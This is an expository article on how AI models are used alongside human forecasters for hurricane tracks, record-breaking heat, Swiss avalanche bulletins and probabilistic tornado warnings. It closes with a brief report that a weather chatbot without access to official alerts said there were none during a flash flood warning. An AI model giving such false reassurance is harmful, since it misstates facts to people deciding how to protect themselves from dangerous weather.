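The centre first used AI models in live operations in 2025. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science operations officer, says in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* that it thoroughly tested the models with its partners before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters then used them as guidance alongside their other tools, starting in late June according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind had released its cyclone model only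 that month, according to WLRN's *'Big leap forward'* (2025), so the tests presumably relied mainly on past storms.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in live use DeepMind's average track was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecast beat the other models, including those that combine several forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind did especially well from 48 to 120 hours. DeepMind stayed ahead of the official track forecast in 2026, at least up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

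The forecasters could see DeepMind's guidance while they wrote the official forecast, so the comparison was not between people and a machine working separately. The result suggests that copying the model's track in 2025 would have made their short-range Atlantic forecasts slightly more accurate, on average. That would be mild underreliance, but they could recognise it only afterwards, because they had no previous season by which to judge the model and the Atlantic had only 13 named storms that year. They also try to avoid abrupt changes between updates, which do not help people planning an evacuation. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

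Hurricane intensity is harder for AI models to predict than track. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI model ECMWF, the European weather centre, also ran in 2025 was excellent on track but had essentially no skill on intensity. A forecaster who trusted its intensity forecasts because its tracks were good could have been badly wrong about the wind. NHC director Michael Brennan says earlier AI models had this weakness because they were trained on global weather data that was not specific to hurricanes. The NHC helped Google train its model on the NHC's own reconstructions of past storms.

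When Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm in October 2025, the forecasters predicted that it would reach Category 5, the highest. They had never predicted this for so weak a storm, and they relied largely on DeepMind's model, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Jamaica had nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better. On intensity, the official forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance, including DeepMind's, up to four days ahead.

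In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle. KSL reports that the NHC kept its forecast close to DeepMind's from the start and predicted a Category 2 hurricane in its first advisory. Isaias briefly reached Category 3 before coming ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2. In Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), Brennan said the official forecasts of the storm's strength were 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's. He also said that DeepMind had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. A forecaster who remembered only Isaias would trust the model's tracks too much, and the NHC has warned against judging AI by single storms.

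Brennan describes DeepMind as one more tool and the official forecast as a blend of the best models. For Isaias, DeepMind's model evidently had a lot of weight in that blend. Brennan's reasons were its record and its consistency from run to run while the physics-based models kept changing. Consistency is useful to planners but is only modest evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same error every six hours. Other AI models also favoured an eastern track, but models trained on the same data can share errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence and averaging their forecasts less helpful.

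Some meteorologists are uneasy about relying on a model they cannot explain. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry says nobody knows why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong. Brennan is less worried because his centre knows what data went into the training. Forecasters can use that knowledge to guess where a model will be weak, but not to determine whether today's forecast is a bad one. Brown points out that a specialist also examines live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. These observations can show that a forecast has started to go wrong.

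### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Most hurricanes resemble earlier ones in the training data, but AI models may also have to forecast weather that goes beyond anything in that data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested how they perform in such cases in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the temperature and wind records set between 1979 and 2017 at each point on a global grid, for each calendar month, and found every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, although a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

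The AI models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, on weather overall, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and forecast them as too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap. The models also tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they shared training data, so a forecaster could not have caught the error by comparing them.

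These models were deterministic, giving a single value and no probability. Their developers had trained them to minimise squared error, which pushes a forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 41°C, and tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 38°C and a 20% chance of being 43°C. The model would forecast the average, 39°C, with no sign of the 20% chance of a record. A single run of a physics-based model would sometimes show 43°C. A probabilistic model could give the 20% chance, which someone deciding on a heat warning needs to know.

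Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this difference explains much of the earlier result. They tested two probabilistic AI models on heat over land in 2022 against ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting points. The AI models forecast records better at every lead time, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the raw physics ensemble predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts, while 9–21% were hotter than every forecast from the AI models.

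Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather. Later evidence on heat does not support this, but it covers only one year and no other kind of weather. The result also depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts are compared with. Against one widely used alternative, the AI models' advantage was inconsistent, and the physics ensemble did better on records at some lead times. The AI models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than any forecast in their ensembles.

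Hurricane winds remain a weakness even for the newer models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a probabilistic DeepMind model located storms more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But the DeepMind model's peak winds were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, and the ensemble's were more accurate. The DeepMind model's spread of possible outcomes also had calibration errors. This global model differs from the hurricane forecasts that the NHC helped to improve, but it shows that a model can do better on location, and on average scores around a storm, and still understate the danger.

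### Why a good average record can mislead

An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose two models each make 1,000 temperature forecasts, including ten for days of record heat.

| | Average error on 990 ordinary days | Average error on 10 record days | Average error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5°C | 5°C | 1.54°C |
| Model B | 2°C | 3°C | 2.01°C |

Model A's overall error is almost a quarter smaller, but it does much worse on the ten days when a heat warning matters most. If its forecasts are too low on all of those days, they may not indicate that a warning is needed.

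Personal experience can mislead a forecaster in the same way. The forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed wanted to use a new product repeatedly before trusting it, but nearly all of that use would fall on ordinary days. A forecaster working with both models would see A perform better day after day and reasonably come to rely on it, then miss a warning on a record-breaking day as a result. Familiarity with older models carries the same risk. Meteorologists best understand the workings of systems like the physics ensemble that missed so many heat records in 2022.

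Testing a model only on disasters does not solve the problem either, because it leaves out false alarms and so rewards models that predict extremes too often, as McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Extreme Weather Bench*. For this reason, they add marginal events to their own collection of heatwaves, freezes and severe storms. Wessel and colleagues avoided this bias by using the old record as a fixed threshold and scoring the forecast chance of passing it for every day, whether or not the record fell. Heat is common enough for such a test to work with a year of data, but Category 5 landfalls are too rare, with only one in the whole 2025 Atlantic season.

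## Swiss avalanche bulletins: the model as one more forecaster

The Swiss avalanche warning service has a rule for how much weight to give a model, whereas forecasters at the National Hurricane Center decide storm by storm how much weight to give an AI model. The Swiss service's software counts the model as another forecaster and combines its assessment with those of two or three human forecasters before they discuss the next day's danger.

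The WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF) in Davos produces the bulletin. Südostschweiz's *Achtung, weisse Gefahr* (2026) describes a team of nine, at least two of whom work on every bulletin. They publish one daily at 17:00 through the winter, and another at 08:00 if the danger is high or rising. Skiers use the bulletin to plan tours, and local authorities use it to protect roads and villages.

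### Five levels and their sub-levels

The bulletin gives each area a danger level from 1 to 5, which summarises how unstable the snow is, how common the unstable spots are and how large the avalanches could be. European warning services share this scale. They will keep the five levels when they revise its details for the winter of 2027/28, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Neue Lawinenskala* (2026). Swiss forecasters also divide every level except the lowest into three sub-levels: minus, neutral (written "=") and plus. A 3+ is close to a 4. The service's software turns the sub-levels into numbers a third of a level apart:

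| Level | Name | Minus, neutral, plus | Share of forecasts, winter 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1.00 only | 21.6% |
| 2 | Moderate | 1.67, 2.00, 2.33 | 33.8% |
| 3 | Considerable | 2.67, 3.00, 3.33 | 39.1% |
| 4 | High | 3.67, 4.00, 4.33 | 5.3% |
| 5 | Very high | 4.67, 5.00, 5.33 | 0.2% |

The danger level applies to the most dangerous slopes in the area, which the bulletin identifies by altitude and the direction they face. In February 2026, for example, SLF's *Avalanche danger* (2026) gave "Considerable (3-)" for slabs of wind-blown snow and listed an altitude of 1,600 m. As a rule of thumb, the danger on other slopes is one level lower.

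A rise of just one sub-level, from 2+ to 3-, can change people's plans. Rhein-Zeitung's *Planung von Skitouren* (2026) repeats the experts' advice that lay people who want to take no risk should stay off unsecured slopes from level 3 upwards.

Nobody can check the calibration of a danger level directly, because it is not a probability, and no instrument measures the true level afterwards. Techel and Schweizer (2017) examined nearly 10,000 danger estimates by trained observers in the field. Even observers less than about 10 km apart disagreed 22% of the time, and observers' estimates matched the regional forecast 76% of the time. Even an excellent model will therefore sometimes disagree with the bulletin.

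### From weather to a danger level

The modelling starts with measurements from 142 automatic weather stations in the Swiss Alps. A physics-based program called SNOWPACK uses them to simulate the layers of snow at each station, on flat ground and on four imaginary 38° slopes facing north, east, south and west. It then uses a weather forecast to continue the simulation into the next day.

A random forest called the danger-level model turns the result into a danger level. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Its inputs include the snowfall over one, three and seven days, the amount of wind-blown snow, how deep a skier would sink and several measures of how stable the simulated layers are. Each of its 1,000 decision trees gives probabilities for levels 1 to 4, and the model averages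 them. Level 5 was so rare in the training data that the developers merged it with level 4.

Suppose 40% of the trees choose level 3 and 60% choose level 4. The most likely level is 4, but the model also calculates an expected value by multiplying each level by its probability:

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6.

The nearest sub-level is 4-. An expected value doesn't show how much the trees disagree, since 3.0 could mean that every tree predicts level 3 or that half predict 2 and half predict 4. This matters little in practice because the model usually puts most of its probability on two neighbouring levels.

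These probabilities are easy to misread. The model learned from danger levels that people had assigned, so a 60% probability of level 4 estimates how likely experts are to rate such conditions a 4, not the chance of an avalanche. SLF has two other models that come closer to estimating that chance. One estimates the probability that the weakest layer in the simulated snow is unstable enough for a person to trigger an avalanche, and the other estimates the probability that a medium-sized or larger avalanche will release by itself. Forecasters can consult both, but the software includes only the danger-level model in its average because the others do not give a danger level.

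Pérez-Guillén and colleagues tested the danger-level model in the winter of 2020–21, before it could influence the bulletin. Only one forecaster saw its output and did not use it to prepare the forecasts. The model gave the same level as the bulletin 70% of the time on the slopes to which the bulletin's level applied. A model that always gave level 3 would have matched roughly 40% of the forecasts. When the model and the bulletin differed, they were nearly always one level apart, and the model's level was usually lower.

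### How the software combines the forecasts

Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, describe the editing software that the service introduced in winter 2023/24. Each forecaster on duty first drafts an assessment for the whole country, independently of the others. Forecasters assess dry and wet avalanches separately, and the model contributes only to the dry-avalanche assessment.

A program called the "virtual forecaster" converts the model's output so that the software can average it with these drafts. A forecaster gives one sub-level for a region's most dangerous slopes, whereas the model gives a number for every station and slope direction. The program therefore estimates values between the stations on a 1 km grid, taking altitude into account. For each of 149 small warning regions, it calculates the median in each altitude band, finds the highest danger and lists the altitudes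 and directions where that level applies.

The software then averages the drafts, giving each one equal weight. Suppose one forecaster chooses 3+ (3.33), another chooses 4- (3.67) and the model gives 3+. The average is

(3.33 + 3.67 + 3.33) / 3 = 3.44,

which is closest to 3+. Without the model, the average would be 3.5, exactly between levels 3 and 4. The model has broken the tie, and the discussion starts at level 3. Had the model given 4-, the average would have been 3.56 and the discussion would have started at level 4.

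Forecasters can describe about ten areas at most, so they combine regions with similar conditions. They then discuss the result, with the individual drafts still visible, and may depart from the average if they have good reason. They can also exclude a draft from the average, such as a trainee's, or the model's if rain has fallen as high up as the weather stations and made the model's output unreliable. Finally, they describe the danger using a catalogue of standard sentences.

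The model was still on trial in the first winter. By February 2025 it was part of the software, as Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher at SLF, explained in an interview with Hartl (2025), in *World of Science*. However, Techel said that the team takes the median of the drafts, not the mean that Winkler and colleagues describe. The two methods can give very different starting points:

| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Model | Mean | Median |
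|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+ | 4- | 3+ | 3.44, or 3+ | 3+ |
| 3- | 3- | 2- | 2.33, or 2+ | 3- |
| 5- | 5- | 4= | 4.44, or 4+ | 5- |

In the second row, both forecasters choose level 3, but the discussion starts at level 2 because of the mean. The third row shows a built-in limit of the model, whose expected value can never exceed 4. On the most dangerous days, the discussion could start at level 4 if the mean includes the model, even though both forecasters think the danger is very high. Forecasters would presumably notice this and exclude the model. Techel told Swissinfo (*Swiss AI model 'listens' to the mountain to detect avalanches*, 2026) that AI errors are especially common at the highest danger levels because the historical data contains few such days.

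With a median, the model has no effect when two forecasters agree exactly. This protects them from a bad model forecast, but it also prevents a good one from shifting the starting point when both have missed something.

### When averaging helps

Winkler and colleagues justify averaging by dividing forecast errors into bias, which pushes in the same direction every time, and noise, which varies at random. Averaging reduces noise. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of r between them, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

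√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

If errors are unrelated (r = 0), averaging two forecasters' estimates reduces the typical error to 71% of one forecaster's, and adding an equally accurate model reduces it to 58%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls only to 87% with two forecasters and to 82% with the model added.

The model can help even if it is less accurate than a human forecaster. If all the errors are unrelated, adding the model to two forecasters improves the mean as long as its typical error is less than about 1.6 times theirs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the limit falls to about 1.2 times. A mediocre model can therefore improve the mean if it makes different mistakes from the forecasters, but can worsen it if it mostly repeats their mistakes and adds some of its own.

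Averaging cannot remove a shared bias. If the forecasters' and the model's danger estimates are all half a level too high, their average will be too.

### How closely the model matches the forecasters

Winkler and colleagues compared the model's sub-levels with the published ones from November 2023 to April 2024. The model's sub-level was within one of the published sub-level in 88% of cases, while two human forecasters are that close to each other in 95% of cases.

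The difference of seven percentage points probably understates how much more the model differs from a forecaster than forecasters differ from each other. A published level reflects several people's judgement, so it should be less noisy, and easier to match, than one person's draft. Forecasters could also see model output that winter, which may have moved the bulletin towards it. The measure is also lenient, because it counts 3+ and 4- as a close match although they are different danger levels. In the earlier test by Pérez-Guillén and colleagues, the model gave the bulletin's exact sub-level only about 30% of the time, excluding level 1.

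Close agreement is reassuring if the forecasters are usually right, but a model that always matched them would add nothing to the average. Researchers need to compare both forecasts with observed avalanches to find out whether the model is accurate when it disagrees with the forecasters.

### Testing both against avalanches

Techel, Purves and colleagues did this for three winters, from 2022/23 to 2024/25, in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (2025). They collected reports of 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 that people had triggered, all dry-snow slabs. The natural ones were at least size 2 on a five-point scale. The human-triggered ones were either that large or had caught someone, and 386 of them had caught someone.

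Nobody records all the slopes where no avalanche happened. The researchers therefore picked 709 points in the mountains, at altitudes typical of avalanches, and looked up the forecasts there on every day with data to see how often each sub-level was forecast. If a sub-level made up 10% of these reference forecasts but 40% of the forecasts where avalanches happened, avalanches were four times as frequent at that sub-level as on average.

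The three models give probabilities, so the researchers sorted these into groups of the same size as the bulletin's sub-levels. For example, 36% of the bulletin's reference values were at level 1, so the lowest 36% of a model's probabilities formed its lowest group. The researchers then calculated how much more frequent avalanches became from each group to the next. A larger increase means better discrimination.

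| Forecast | Typical increase per step, natural avalanches | Typical increase per step, human-triggered avalanches |
|---|---|---|
| Published bulletin | 2.20–2.26 times | 1.53–1.67 times |
| Danger-level model | 2.00 times | 1.46–1.48 times |
| Instability model | 1.63 times | 1.46–1.48 times |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 times | Not tested |

The bulletin has a range of results because the researchers compared it with each model on slightly different data. Its advantage was small but statistically significant in most comparisons, though not against the natural-avalanche model. Natural avalanches were about 1,200 times as frequent in the bulletin's highest group as in its lowest, compared with 1,163 times for the danger-level model and 286 times for the instability model.

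Techel and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasters had an unfair advantage. While writing the bulletin, the forecasters could see the models' output, as well as reports of recent avalanches and field observations that the models did not receive. The study therefore compares people using models with models alone. It cannot show how well the forecasters would have done without the models, or whether they slightly outperformed the models because of better judgement or just better information.

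The human-triggered avalanches are also a less reliable test than the natural ones. When the bulletin announces level 4, most skiers stay away, so they trigger fewer avalanches and the bulletin looks less accurate than it is. The models' forecasts were not public, so skiers could not react to them directly. An earlier paper, *Human vs. machine* (Techel, Helfenstein and colleagues, 2024), partly addressed this by using 3,173 points from skiers' GPS tracks as examples of slopes skied without an avalanche. It found no significant difference between the models and the bulletin, but it covered only one winter and 244 avalanches.

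Neither study tests whether the model's numbers are suitable for averaging. Sorting the probabilities into groups keeps only their order, so a danger-level model that was always one level too low would get the same score as one that was exactly right. The software averages the levels themselves, so such a bias would affect the result. In 2020–21 the model's level was more often below the bulletin's than above it, and these results cannot show which was right.

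### How independent is the model?

The forecasters and the model assess the danger separately, but their errors may not be independent, because the model's developers trained it on 20 years of danger levels assigned by the service's own forecasters. They trained one version on the levels as published, and it reproduced the forecasters' tendency to err on the side of caution. They trained another on a smaller set of levels that experts had checked against later evidence. The service chose the second version, which should have removed some of the shared bias, although people still decided which levels were correct in its training data.

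The model and the forecasters also depend on the same weather data, so both may put the danger too low if the weather forecast misses a snowstorm. They do not always make the same error, though. In March 2021 the weather model predicted too little snow near Davos. Partly for that reason, the danger-level model stayed below level 4, but the bulletin still reached level 4.

Sciena's *AI* quotes Techel as saying that "the models make different mistakes to us", and the best reason to expect this is that forecasters have information the model lacks. Techel told Hartl that when he hears of large avalanches, he takes them into account for the next day's forecast, while the model calculates only from the weather and simulated snow. In that case his own assessment is probably better. But the model processes every station in the same way, and forecasters have time to examine only some of the data.

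But some of those mistakes are predictable. When an old weak layer persists deep in the snow, the model lowers its danger rating faster than the forecasters do. In February 2021, its rating for a station near Davos fell from 3 to 1.5, while the bulletin's came down gradually from 3+. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues found that the model agreed less with the bulletin in regions where such layers were common. Its output depended mostly on recent snowfall and much less on measures of stability, which may explain why its rating drops soon after the snow stops.

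Techel said the service does not yet know whether the model is missing the weak layers or the forecasters are too cautious. Averaging treats the difference as random error. If the model is missing the layers, the mean will be too low every day that the weak layer lasts. Researchers could examine the days when an old weak layer was the main problem and the model was at least two sub-levels below the bulletin. If avalanches were as frequent on those days as on other days with the same bulletin level, the forecasters were right to keep the danger level high.

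Forecasters can also make the drafts less independent. Techel told Swissinfo that he still goes through the data and forms his own forecast before using the models to test it, much as Kramar does in Pittsburgh. But if he changes his draft after seeing the danger-level model, and the software then averages that draft with the same model, the average counts the model's evidence twice.

### Does the average anchor the discussion?

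According to VOL.AT's *Künstliche Intelligenz prognostiziert Lawinengefahr ein* (2022), three forecasters used to assess the danger independently, then compare their joint view with the model's output and reconsider it. Now the model helps to set the danger level at which their discussion begins.

Psychologists use the term anchoring for the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Techel used the word approvingly when he told Hartl that the team should start from a "statistically relatively strong anchor", so that a forceful colleague cannot simply push through a personal view. Hartl asked how this would work if the drafts were 3+ and 4- and the model gave 3+. Techel said the discussion would start at 3+, and a forecaster who thought level 3 was too low would have to explain why to the others, using data as far as possible.

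This rule is sensible when the drafts differ because of noise, since the average is then likely to be better than any one of them. It works less well when they differ because one person knows more. Suppose a forecaster has just heard of several large avalanches and chooses 4-, while the model and a colleague who has not heard of them both give 3=. The median is 3=, although 4- may be the only draft that reflects the news. The discussion should correct this, but if people stay close to the median, the bulletin may end up at 3+.

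The option to exclude the model creates a different risk, that forecasters will use it mainly when the model contradicts them. The average would then only confirm what they already thought. Rain at the weather stations is a good reason to exclude the model, because forecasters can recognise the problem without looking at the model's result. Recording the reason for each exclusion, and later comparing the excluded forecasts with observed avalanches, would show whether forecasters are excluding the model for good reasons or because it disagrees with them.

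The model's influence could also grow as the bulletin becomes more detailed. Rhein-Zeitung reports that since November 2026 the bulletin has given separate information for each of the 149 warning regions. The year before, Techel told Hartl that two or three people could not assess and describe every region individually unless a machine did much of the work. A forecaster who has not looked closely at a region has little basis for departing from the average there.

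None of the published comparisons measures anchoring, because they examine only the model's output and the final bulletin. UiT's *GUESSED WP2* describes a Norwegian-led project that could help fill this gap by studying voting and discussion among experts who rate Swiss avalanche danger. A direct test would secretly alter the starting level shown to forecasters. This would be irresponsible with a live bulletin, so they would work in pairs on archived days that they do not remember. Each would write a draft, and the software would then show the pair the average as a starting level, raised by one sub-level in some randomly chosen cases and lowered by one in others. The change contains no information about the snow, so any effect on the final level would be anchoring.

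If a quarter of the change persisted, the raised and lowered cases would end up half a sub-level apart on average. If final levels otherwise vary by about one sub-level around the levels predicted from the drafts, the experiment would need roughly 63 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same pairs assessed many cases, because decisions by the same pair would be similar.

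Some anchoring might be harmless, or even useful, if the true average is usually better than what the forecasters would agree on without it. The experiment should include one group that sees the true average and another that sees only the individual drafts, and compare both groups' final levels with the avalanches that followed. If the pairs without an average did better, the service could keep the model but show the average only after the forecasters had explained their drafts to each other.

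## Public tornado warnings: percentages and chatbot advice

People under a US tornado warning have to decide whether to take shelter. They have less information than the forecaster who issued it, because everyone in the warned area gets the same warning, with no probability. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* that the danger can vary a great deal within that area.

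*The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) cites an average of 8 to 10 minutes between a warning and the tornado in 2016–2020, and a false alarm rate of about 70%. Many people do not act on tornado warnings. One study of the 2008–2010 tornado seasons found that people inside a warned area were no more likely to take shelter than people elsewhere in the same county.

The National Weather Service has been considering public warnings that give a probability for each place, as the trial forecasts in Norman did. A house directly in the storm's path might get 40%, and one near the edge of the outline 10%. The Norman trials did not test whether the public would make better decisions with these probabilities.

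People already estimate their own risk from a plain warning outline. In experiments with 5,564 members of the US public, Klockow and McPherson (2014, *The effect of warning design on subjective risk estimates*) found that people inferred uncertainty from plain warnings according to their distance from the storm. These estimates can be badly wrong. In research that Fields reviews, people tended to see the centre of the outline as the most dangerous place, but the risk was much higher along the edge nearest the tornado.

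### Forty storms with seven updates each

Percentages might be too hard to follow when they change every few minutes as a storm moves. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* with 489 psychology students at the University of Washington. Each student faced 40 simulated storms in turn and received seven forecasts for each as it approached an imaginary home. After every forecast, the student could take shelter, decide against it or wait for the next update. The first two choices were final for that storm.

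Students started with 24,000 points. Shelter cost 303 points at the first update and rose to 447 at the seventh, because moving late is more dangerous. Waiting was free for the first three updates and cost 20 points at each update after that. Students who had not taken shelter when a tornado hit their home lost 1,500 points, worth one dollar of prize money.

The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one of five forecast formats. The students then marked how likely a hit was on a line from "impossible" to "certain". All five groups marked it too high on average, especially when the true chance was between 25% and 40%:

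| Format | Forecast when the true chance was 30% | Average overestimate at 25–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and warning | "Warning" | 34 percentage points |
| Colour | Orange bar | 42 points |
| Colour and range | Orange bar with "25%–40%" | 34 points |
| Range | "25%–40%" | 25 points |
| Single percentage | "30%" | 18 points |

Even students who had just read "30%" put their mark well above it, so part of the error may come from how people use a line without numbers. That would affect every group, so it does not explain why students did so much worse with colour than with a percentage. Students who saw both the colour and the range overestimated less than those who saw only the colour, but more than those who saw only the range.

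Colour also led students to confuse how likely a tornado was with how destructive it would be. The instructions said that every storm would bring the same wind speeds, so students' ratings of the expected damage should have stayed constant. In the colour group, they rose and fell with the ratings of likelihood (the average correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.58 in the group shown a single percentage). This confusion is most dangerous when a violent tornado is possible but unlikely, because a resident who sees green may conclude that the tornado would do little damage if it came.

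For *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, Demuth, Morss and colleagues (2020) interviewed 36 people living in or near Tuscaloosa, Alabama. The interviewees reasoned systematically about severity and did not merely confuse it with likelihood, which suggests a more charitable reading of the students' responses. The students had been told that severity was fixed, but a resident looking at a real warning has to infer it from whatever clues there are.

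The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on understanding. After each storm, the students rated their trust in the forecast, averaging about 50 out of 100 with a single percentage and 43 with colour alone. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the percentage and the ordinary watch-and-warning format was not. Gulacsik and colleagues suggest that students trusted the colour format less because it made them expect more tornadoes than occurred.

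### Who made the better decisions?

Students who saw a single percentage took shelter in 26% of storms, compared with 37% for those who saw watches and warnings and 36% for those who saw colour. Over 40 storms, that is about 10 trips to the shelter instead of 15. The percentage group still made better decisions than either of the other groups, measured by expected value, which is the average result of a choice if the same situation came up many times. Its advantage over the watch-and-warning group was modest, at 0.4 of a standard deviation. The percentage group decided about a third of an update too late, while the watch-and-warning group decided about a third of an update too early.

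This result is surprising because the experimenters had matched the warnings to the payoffs. A warning appeared only when taking shelter was the best choice, and a watch appeared only when waiting was. Students could have made perfect decisions by taking shelter at every warning and at no other time, but the watch-and-warning group often took shelter when waiting was the better choice.

The payoffs determine whether those extra trips were mistakes. Dividing the cost of shelter by the 1,500-point loss gives a threshold for sheltering of 20% at the first update and 30% at the last. At a 10% chance, staying at home lost 150 points on average, half the cost of the cheapest shelter, so the students who stayed were right.

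A 10% chance of a tornado justifies sheltering only when the loss from not sheltering is more than ten times the cost of sheltering. With a penalty of 6,000 points instead of 1,500 and the same cost of shelter, the average loss from not sheltering at 10% would have been 600 points, and the threshold for sheltering would have been between 5% and 7.5%. Much of the caution that counted against the watch-and-warning group would then have counted in its favour. The higher penalty may be closer to real life for a family with a basement, since half an hour downstairs is a minor inconvenience compared with a serious injury. Sheltering is harder for someone in a mobile home who has to drive to a shelter at night, but the harm from a tornado would also be greater.

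### When a percentage keeps people at home

*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments comparing the plain outline with five formats that showed probabilities. Showing probabilities improved understanding of the risk in both experiments, and here it also led to more trust than the plain outline did. The effect on decisions depended on where the outline was drawn.

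When the edge of the warning outline marked a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct shelter decisions in low-probability areas than people who saw only the outline, and more in high-probability areas. Apparently the payoffs favoured shelter even near the edge, but some people stayed where they were because the probability was low. The two effects roughly balanced, and overall expected value did not differ between the two formats.

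An example with invented figures shows how they can balance. Taking shelter costs 1, and being hit without shelter costs 20. A warning covers 900 homes with a 10% chance of a hit and 100 homes with a 50% chance, and under a plain outline 60% of each group take shelter. Percentages lower that to 50% in the first group and raise it to 70% in the second:

| Chance of a hit | Homes | Change in homes sheltering | Benefit of shelter per home | Overall effect |
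|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 fewer | (0.1 × 20) − 1 = 1 | Loss of 90 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 more | (0.5 × 20) − 1 = 9 | Gain of 90 |

The two kinds of warning have the same expected value, but their consequences differ. Of the 90 homes that no longer shelter, nine are expected to be hit, compared with five of the ten that now do. Percentages therefore leave an expected four more homes hit without shelter, and the only benefit is that 80 fewer households interrupt their evening. A weather service whose first duty is to save lives might reasonably reject that exchange.

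When the edge of the warning outline was set at a probability of about 30%, people who saw probabilities did better overall than those who saw only the outline. This fits the rest of the evidence, since a smaller outline leaves out the places where people had stayed home because the probability was low. But if a service warned only above 30%, more tornadoes would occur outside its warnings.

People who do not take shelter may still respond to a forecast in other ways. Qin and colleagues interviewed people with experience of tornadoes, who said that at a 10% probability they would not take shelter but would look for more information and pass it on. In *Southeastern U.S. Residents' Perceptions and Responses to Evolving Probabilistic Tornado Forecasts*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) found a similar response among 36 residents who saw a probability map two hours ahead, followed by a warning.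 Many treated the early map like a tornado watch, saying they would not worry immediately but would follow later forecasts. They took the risk to themselves more seriously once the warning came.

The benefit of probabilistic warnings depends on whether people who wait for more information reach shelter in time. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) assumes that most will, because earlier surveys found that most people in a tornado's actual path took shelter. Ugarov surveyed Americans in tornado-prone states online about what they would do at various probabilities, and 59% said they would act on a 10% chance. He estimated that probabilistic warnings would reduce deaths and save society $76–139 million a year compared with the present ones.

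Ugarov counts looking for more information as acting, so that figure is less inconsistent with the interviews than it looks. His 10% was also the chance of a tornado within 10 miles (16 km), so the chance of one hitting a person's own house was far lower. His estimate is based on what people said they would do. Spending five minutes looking for confirmation uses up half the lead time of a typical warning.

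Fields's results were less favourable to percentages. He showed 347 people either a traditional or a probabilistic warning three times. Those with the traditional warning rated a tornado as more likely and more severe, and were more inclined to protect themselves. People found the probabilistic warning more novel and dramatic, but it did not require significantly more mental effort. Higher ratings are not necessarily better, because Gulacsik and colleagues found that ordinary warnings made people overestimate the danger, and a format that corrects this error will lower their ratings of likelihood. Fields concludes that probabilities strengthen the sense of threat where the risk is greatest and weaken it further away.

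Most of these studies found that people can understand a percentage. Their results differ on whether it makes people safer, largely because they use different definitions of a good response to a 10% chance of a tornado. None of them observed people during a real tornado. The students in Gulacsik and colleagues' study mostly came from a state where tornadoes are rare, and they could lose at most a dollar.

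### Chatbots that cannot see the warning

Some people now ask a chatbot what to do in bad weather, and its answer may be wrong about whether a warning exists. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, noticed this while testing Stormwise, a weather assistant he had built, during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. The output of a version without access to official alerts was that there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

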